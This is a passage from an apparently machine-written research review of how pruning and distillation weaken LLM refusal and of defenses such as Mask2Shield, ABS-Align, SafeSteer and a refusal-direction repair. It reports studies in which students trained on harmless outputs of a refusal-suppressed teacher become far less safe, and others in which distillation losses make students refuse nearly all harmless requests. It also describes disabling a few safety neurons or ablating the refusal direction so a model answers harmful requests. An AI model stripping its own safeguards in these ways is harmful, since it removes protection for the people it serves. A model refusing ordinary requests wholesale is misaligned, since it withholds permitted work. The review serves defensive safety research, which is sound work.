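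Information in the text better explains the effect in Tang and Yen's students. Granite doesn't share starting weights with Qwen3-32B, and the effect persisted after other models paraphrased the text. Angell and colleagues' distilled students also came to resemble teachers from other families after training on harmless answers. Models trained on similar text may develop similar associations, so word choices that accompany caution in one model could encourage caution in another.

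König's experiment can't separate the two accounts. The students had their teachers' weights, but they also trained on ordinary prose, and a teacher with suppressed refusal may write fewer warnings and qualifications even in answers to harmless questions. Training a Llama student on the steered Qwen teacher's answers would help separate them. If the Llama student became nearly as unsafe as the Qwen student, the text alone would explain most of the effect. Tang and Yen's experiment lacks the opposite comparison, a student that starts as a copy of Qwen3-32B. That comparison would show how much shared weights add.

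### What changes inside the student

Neither König and colleagues nor Tang and Yen measured their student models' activations. Several other studies from 2026 did, but they examined preferences such as a favorite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how a system prompt about an animal shifts the teacher's average activations, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's. The two shifts became closely aligned during training, but their cosine stayed at about 0.1 when the student was trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. Adding the student's shift to the untrained model produced the preference for the animal, and undoing it in the student removed more than half of that preference. Students also learned random vectors from teachers steered with them, but gained no recognizable trait. The missing control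 in König's study therefore matters more, because a random vector could affect refusal as a side effect.

Hadley and Gultepe's results agree with those of Blank and colleagues for steered teachers but not for prompted ones. Students of steered teachers reproduced the teacher's vector at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without any such vector, and training a single vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers failed. Blank and colleagues computed the teacher's vector differently and ran their main tests on other models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

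A single vector can't reproduce everything a student can learn. On a letter-counting task, Dubiński and colleagues raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8% with the best steering vector they could find, while a student trained on the skilled teacher's unrelated answers reached 59.8%. For simple traits, however, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that a constant part of the student's change accounts for much of the effect. They could identify the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone.

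König's teachers were steered, so their students probably learned something close to a constant shift away from refusal. The usual comparison of refusal directions would not detect this shift. In the earlier example, two harmful requests lay at 7 and 5.8 along the refusal direction, two harmless ones lay at 0.8 and 2, and the model refused anything above 5. A constant shift of −1.5 moves them to 5.5, 4.3, −0.7 and 0.5. The student now answers the second harmful request, because 4.3 is below the threshold. But the difference between the harmful and harmless averages is the same vector as before, so its cosine with the original direction is 1 and the projection gap is still 5.

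To test for such a shift, researchers would have to compare the student's internal representations of the same requests before and after distillation, then undo the shift and see whether refusals return. If this lowered attack success in the Qwen student from 60% to about the control's 6%, the old refusal mechanism would still be there, but what the student learned from harmless answers would have kept its activation below the threshold for refusing.

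## Keeping or restoring safety in a compressed model

Developers can protect refusal before compressing a model, during or after pruning, or while distilling it into a student. Some precautions take very little effort, such as putting refusals in the calibration data, including harmful requests in the healing data, or leaving out the chat template when distilling harmless skills. Researchers have also proposed methods that act directly on the parts of a model that produce refusals.

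### Spreading refusal out before compression

In many chat models, refusal depends heavily on a small set of neurons (individual MLP units). Anyone who downloads such a model can switch those neurons off, so that it answers harmful requests but otherwise works normally. Two methods from 2026 address this weakness by training the model to refuse without those neurons.

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, first find the units most closely associated with harmful requests. While training on a harmful request, they set those units to zero, so the model has to learn the refusal with its other parts. In the same update, they give the whole model a harmless request and compare its answer with that of a frozen copy of the original:

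L = 5 · CE(refusal, model with units off) + 0.5 · KL(original ‖ whole model)

The training used 600 pairs of requests, and most runs took less than an hour on one GPU. The researchers then searched each trained model again for units linked to safety and switched those off. Across ten models, this procedure produced harmful answers to between 80 and 279 of 313 requests before the training, and to between 1 and 44 after it.

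The controls rule out extra practice at refusing as the explanation. When tested with its safety units off, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 2 harmful answers after the full training, 220 after the same training with no units switched off, and 209 after training with random units switched off. Without the KL term, the model gave no harmful answers, but 73 of its 100 responses to school mathematics problems contained refusal phrases. Even with the term, Gemma-7B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 33% to 26%.

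Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, call their version ABS-Align. They switch off the safety units in stages, starting with the most important, while training the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. At the end they switch all the units back on. In Gemma-2-2B, targeted removal of units had raised a harmfulness score to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.50 after training with random units off and 0.23 after ABS-Align. The four trained models refused 1% to 4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, about as many as before, although the training included other prompts from the same collection.

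ABS-Align also made models more resistant to the removal of their refusal direction. With that direction removed, Gemma-2-2B had a harmfulness score of 0.80 before ABS-Align training and 0.08 after. The scores for Llama-3.2-3B were 0.57 and 0.30. After training, refusal in these models apparently depends less on one direction. This would complicate later comparisons with pruned copies, because a copy that still refused without the direction might have inherited that ability from the unpruned model.

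Neither study tested Wanda, quantization, layer removal or distillation. The closest test was by Ying and colleagues, who deleted a random 10% of the MLP units in a trained Llama-3.2-1B. The model then gave harmful answers to 2 of 313 requests. But they didn't delete random units from the untrained model for comparison, and they checked for coherent text only after targeted deletion.

Spreading refusal over several components may help it survive pruning. Suppose pruning deletes each component with a probability of 50%. A refusal that depends on one component survives half the time, while a refusal that any of three components can produce survives 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the deletions are independent, but if all three components are active mainly on harmful requests, Wanda may give them all low scores on ordinary text and delete them together. Distillation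 would be less likely to preserve the benefit, since training a student only on outputs does not reward copying the spread of refusal over many units.

### Choosing what to keep during pruning

Probe pruning decides which parts of a model to skip for each batch of requests. This saves computation but not storage, because the next batch may need different parts. It runs a small sample of the batch's activations a few layers ahead to score each channel (one number in the vector entering a weight matrix). Like Wanda, it combines the size of the channel's activations with the size of its weights, and it skips the lowest-scoring channels.

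*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for harmful requests. The method records how active each channel is on harmful and on harmless prompts, and converts each record into shares that add up to 1. It does the same for each new batch, then measures the KL divergence of the batch's shares from each record. Suppose two channels have shares of (0.7, 0.3) for the batch, (0.8, 0.2) for harmful prompts and (0.4, 0.6) for harmless ones. The divergence is 0.03 from the harmful record and 0.18 from the harmless one, so the batch looks harmful.

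When that happens, the program reserves places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. With 1,000 channels and 30% pruning, 700 channels remain. Patel and colleagues reserve 300 of those places and fill the other 400 by score. (As printed, their inequality would reserve the places when a batch looks harmless, but this is probably a slip, because their description gives the opposite rule.)

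The reported 50% improvement in refusal rates is a relative gain for one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 30% pruning, it refused 38% of prompts under ordinary probe pruning and 57% with the added check, a rise of 19 percentage points. The relative gain was 13% for Gemma-3-12B and 37% for a third model, presumably Qwen2.5-14B, although the text repeats the name Llama-2.

Patel and colleagues don't give refusal rates before pruning, so it is unclear how much of the original model's refusal this preserves. They set the unpruned model's accuracy at telling harmful from harmless prompts to 100% by definition. By that standard, the pruned Llama's accuracy rose from 62% to 74% with the check, which suggests that it wasn't simply refusing more of everything. Several of these figures don't match between the text and the table, so small differences mean little.

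Patel and colleagues reserve these channels because they expect some of them to produce refusals. But a channel could be active on harmful prompts because it represents the prompts' subject matter or helps to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues traced the writing of harmful answers to different weights from those for refusal. Reserving an equal number of channels chosen another way would test whether this choice matters. Without that control, the result shows that the model behaves better, but not that the method preserved its refusal mechanism.

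### Strengthening the refusal direction after pruning

Chhabra and Khalili repair a model that has already lost weights. They take the original model's refusal direction r and the layer it came from, then edit the two matrices in that layer of the pruned model that write to the residual stream:

W ← W + α r rᵀ W

For an input x, the new output is Wx + α (r · Wx) r, where α is 0.02 for attention and 0.01 for the MLP. The edit therefore amplifies the part of the old output that lies along r.

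For example, if the residual stream is two-dimensional, with r = (3, 4) and α = 0.01, an old output of (2, 1) has a dot product of 10 with r. The edit adds 0.01 · 10 · (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4), so the new output is (2.3, 1.4). Since r has length 5, the output's component along r rises from 10/5 = 2 to 12.5/5 = 2.5. The component perpendicular to r stays the same.

In general, the edit multiplies the part of an output along r by 1 + α‖r‖². This factor is 1.25 here, but would be only 1.01 if r had a length of 1. Chhabra and Khalili print the formula with the unscaled vector and don't report its length, so the strength of their edit is unclear. The edit also moves outputs that point away from refusal further in that direction, so it can widen the gap between harmful and harmless requests. Adding r to every activation would instead push both toward refusal.

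They applied the repair to five pruned models and measured attack success in four ways. Of the 20 results, 16 fell, three did not change and one rose by 2.4%. These are relative changes:

| Pruned model | Plain requests | Altered sampling, no instruction markers | Suffix attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, Wanda, safety data | −41% | −14% | −15% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, ordinary data | −17% | −12.5% | −41% |
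| Llama-2, magnitude | −20% | +2.4% | −14.2% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, safety data | −18.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, ordinary data | −33.3% | −17.9% | −16.6% |

The changes look smaller in absolute terms. The 41% fall in suffix attacks takes the rate from 24% to about 14%, compared with 9% in the unpruned model. That difference of 10 requests in 100 is not quite large enough to rule out chance. Chhabra and Khalili pruned the model with safety data and got about the same rate, 13%, without any repair. The Llama-3 figures may also contain errors, because the version pruned with safety data answered only one plain request in 100, and a count of one can't fall by 18.4%.

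The repaired models' accuracy on five ordinary benchmarks stayed within two points of the unrepaired models' accuracy. The repair needs no training, but it fills in the zeros in the edited matrices, so the layer containing them is no longer sparse. Chhabra and Khalili didn't test whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests.

If strengthening the original direction restores refusals, later layers probably still respond to it, which would mean that pruning weakened the old mechanism rather than replacing it. But the edit could also reduce attack success for other reasons. Chhabra and Khalili computed their attack suffixes in advance, and an attack fitted to particular weights may stop working after almost any change to those weights.

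A control would use the same formula with a random direction. Among thousands of dimensions, a random direction captures much less of a layer's output than the refusal direction does, so researchers would have to raise α until both edits changed the output by the same amount. The case for a weakened mechanism would be much stronger if only the refusal direction lowered attack success and the model still answered harmless requests. A second test would remove the original direction from the pruned model. Chhabra and Khalili confirmed that a single direction controlled refusal after the repair, but this was already true before it.

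### Training a student to match a teacher's components

A student with a different width can't use the teacher's refusal direction, so this repair wouldn't work on it. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) trains the student to match parts of the teacher's circuit as well as its answers. The paper tests this on two tasks unrelated to safety: tracking which object is in which box, and working out what a character in a story believes. The teacher was an 8B Llama 3, and the students had 1 and 3 billion parameters.

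They began with attention heads already known to matter for each task. To pair heads across the two models, they disabled one head at a time in each and measured the remaining accuracy. The baseline cancels out in their formula, so it pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar accuracy, rather than heads of similar importance, as they describe it. Suppose the teacher's accuracy falls from 85% to 70% without one head, and the student's falls from 72% to 70% without another. The formula matches these heads perfectly, although the first matters much more.

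The training loss adds a penalty for each pair:

L = task loss + λ · Σ (1 − CKA(student head, teacher head))

CKA, which compares how two components group the same examples, works for heads of different widths. Training changed only the matched heads, about 11% to 15% of the student's heads.

| Training of the 3B student | Tracking objects | Inferring beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 58% |
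| All weights, teacher's answers | 78% | 63% |
| Whole layers matched | 79% | 63% |
| Heads matched at random | 63% | 49% |
| Heads matched by the formula | 82% | 65% |
| Teacher | 85% | 76% |

Wadhwa and colleagues also checked the mechanism directly by measuring how much each head in the 1B student affected the answer on the object task. They then compared the ranking with that of the matched teacher heads. The correlation was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training the same heads on answers alone, and 0.55 after circuit distillation. The loss rewards similar activations, not similar causal effects, so the higher correlation is fairly good evidence that part of the mechanism transferred.

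Applying the method to refusal would be difficult because it requires access to the teacher's weights, a known circuit and a student that already has a weak version of the ability. Researchers haven't yet identified a complete circuit for refusal, and a student with no safety training might not have any heads worth matching.

### How the distillation loss moves refusal rates

In on-policy distillation, the developer can compare the student with the teacher one token at a time or over the student's whole answer. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) found that this choice can determine whether the student learns to refuse appropriately or to refuse nearly everything.

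In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with Qwen3-8B as its teacher on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. When the loss was computed over whole answers, the student came to refuse nearly all requests, both harmful and harmless. With token-level losses, it refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than before training, and both refusal rates moved closer to the teacher's. The over-refusal also appeared with a Gemma teacher and student.

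Strauss and colleagues show why this happens. The loss over whole answers acts like a token-level loss with a different teacher, whose probability for a token v is proportional to

p(v) · exp(−D(v))

Here p(v) is the real teacher's probability, and D(v) measures how much the student and teacher differ in what they would write after v. Refusals are short and similar, while helpful answers vary much more, so D is small after a word like "Sorry".

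Suppose the teacher gives "Sorry" 10% and "Sure" 90% after a harmless request, with D = 0.5 after "Sorry" and D = 5 after "Sure". The product is 0.1 · e^(−0.5) = 0.061 for "Sorry" and 0.9 · e^(−5) = 0.006 for "Sure". Rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of "Sorry" is 91%. The training pushes the student toward refusing because the two models' predictions are much closer after "Sorry" than after "Sure", even though the teacher would refuse only 10% of the time.

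A token-level loss can use either forward KL, which is KL(teacher ‖ student), or reverse KL, which is KL(student ‖ teacher). All the token-level losses moved refusal rates in the right direction, but this student already refused some requests. The choice could matter for a badly damaged model that almost never refuses. Suppose the teacher assigns 90% probability to "Sorry" and 10% to "Sure", while the student assigns them 0.1% and 99.9%. The gradient that raises the student's score for "Sorry" is 0.90 − 0.001 = 0.899 with forward KL but about 0.009 with reverse KL, which multiplies the gradient by the student's probability for "Sorry". Strauss and colleagues confirmed the difference on a coding task that required unfamiliar tools, not on refusal.

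### Using a steered copy as the teacher

A developer may not have a larger teacher that refuses well. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) makes a teacher from the student itself by adding the model's refusal direction to its activations at one layer. This teacher refuses almost everything, including 95% to 100% of harmless instructions. The student starts as the same model without steering, writes answers to 100 harmful requests, and learns from the teacher's token probabilities.

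To protect other abilities, they compute the loss on only 50 tokens. They choose the tokens whose probabilities rise most under steering, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The loss at each position is

L = Σ p_student · ln(p_student / p_teacher)

with the sum limited to those tokens. Cutting the sum short has a side effect. For a single token, the loss is lowest when the student's probability is 1/e, or 37%, of the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Sorry" 80%, the loss is lowest when the student gives it about 29%. This may help to explain why the student doesn't become as extreme as its teacher. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, average attack success in Qwen2.5-7B fell further, from 1.5% to 0.2%, but its general ability fell by three points.

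| Model | Attack success | Harmless instructions refused | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 2.2% → 4.0% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 1.4% → 2.7% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 1.6% → 1.2% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The gains are clear in the Qwen models and small in the Llama models, which Li and colleagues trained with a learning rate ten times lower. The harmless instructions were ordinary, so the models could refuse questions that merely sound dangerous more often. In Llama-3.2-3B, general ability also fell by 4.5 points when the model sampled its answers more randomly.

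The choice of tokens is critical. When Li and colleagues selected tokens from the unsteered model's answers, most were line breaks and other formatting. Training on those tokens raised the rate of successful attacks against Llama-3-8B from 1% to 75% on one benchmark.

The student was the same size as its teacher and had lost no weights, so the experiment did not test compression. The method also needs a model that can already refuse. It could plausibly repair a pruned model whose refusal direction still works, using the original, unpruned model as the steered teacher, but Li and colleagues didn't try this. Success would show that the student had learned to produce the words of a refusal, perhaps without any change to its old refusal direction.

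### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in what they have been shown to preserve. Only circuit distillation has direct evidence that it transfers a mechanism, and that evidence is about tracking objects rather than safety.

| Method | What the tests support | Main cost | Refusal of harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask2Shield | Refusal without the main safety units | Fine-tuning all weights on 600 pairs | No refusal phrases on mathematics in three models |
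| ABS-Align | Refusal without those units or one direction | Preference training on about 2,000 examples | 1% to 4% of prompts that sound dangerous |
| Alignment-aware probe pruning | More refusals after pruning | A check on every batch | No separate rate |
| Chhabra and Khalili's repair | Somewhat fewer successful attacks | One layer is no longer sparse | Not measured |
| Circuit distillation | Part of a circuit for an ordinary skill | A known circuit and the teacher's weights | Not measured |
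| SafeSteer | More refusals in an uncompressed model | Training on 100 harmful requests | 1% to 4% of ordinary instructions |
| Token-level on-policy distillation | Refusal rates closer to the teacher's | The teacher scores every token | Moves toward the teacher's 17.5% |

For a model that a developer has already pruned, Chhabra and Khalili's edit is the easiest to try, though the developer would need to check for over-refusal. Healing or token-level distillation can probably restore more of the behavior, but may teach the model to refuse in a new way. Mask2Shield and ABS-Align have the best controls. Researchers could easily test them against ordinary compression by pruning or quantizing a model with and without the prior training and comparing the two versions at the same level of general ability.

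None of these results comes from a model that researchers fine-tuned again afterwards. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude deliberate fine-tuning attacks from their study, and Ying and colleagues say that their results don't show resistance to retraining. This omission is serious because further training made two of the distilled students in *Can Native Safety Travel?* much easier to attack. A final round of preference training might also leave problems that refusal tests miss, as it did in Tang and Yen's students. Researchers could test whether repairs last by fine-tuning the repaired and unrepaired models on the same harmless data, then measuring how often each refuses harmful and harmless requests.
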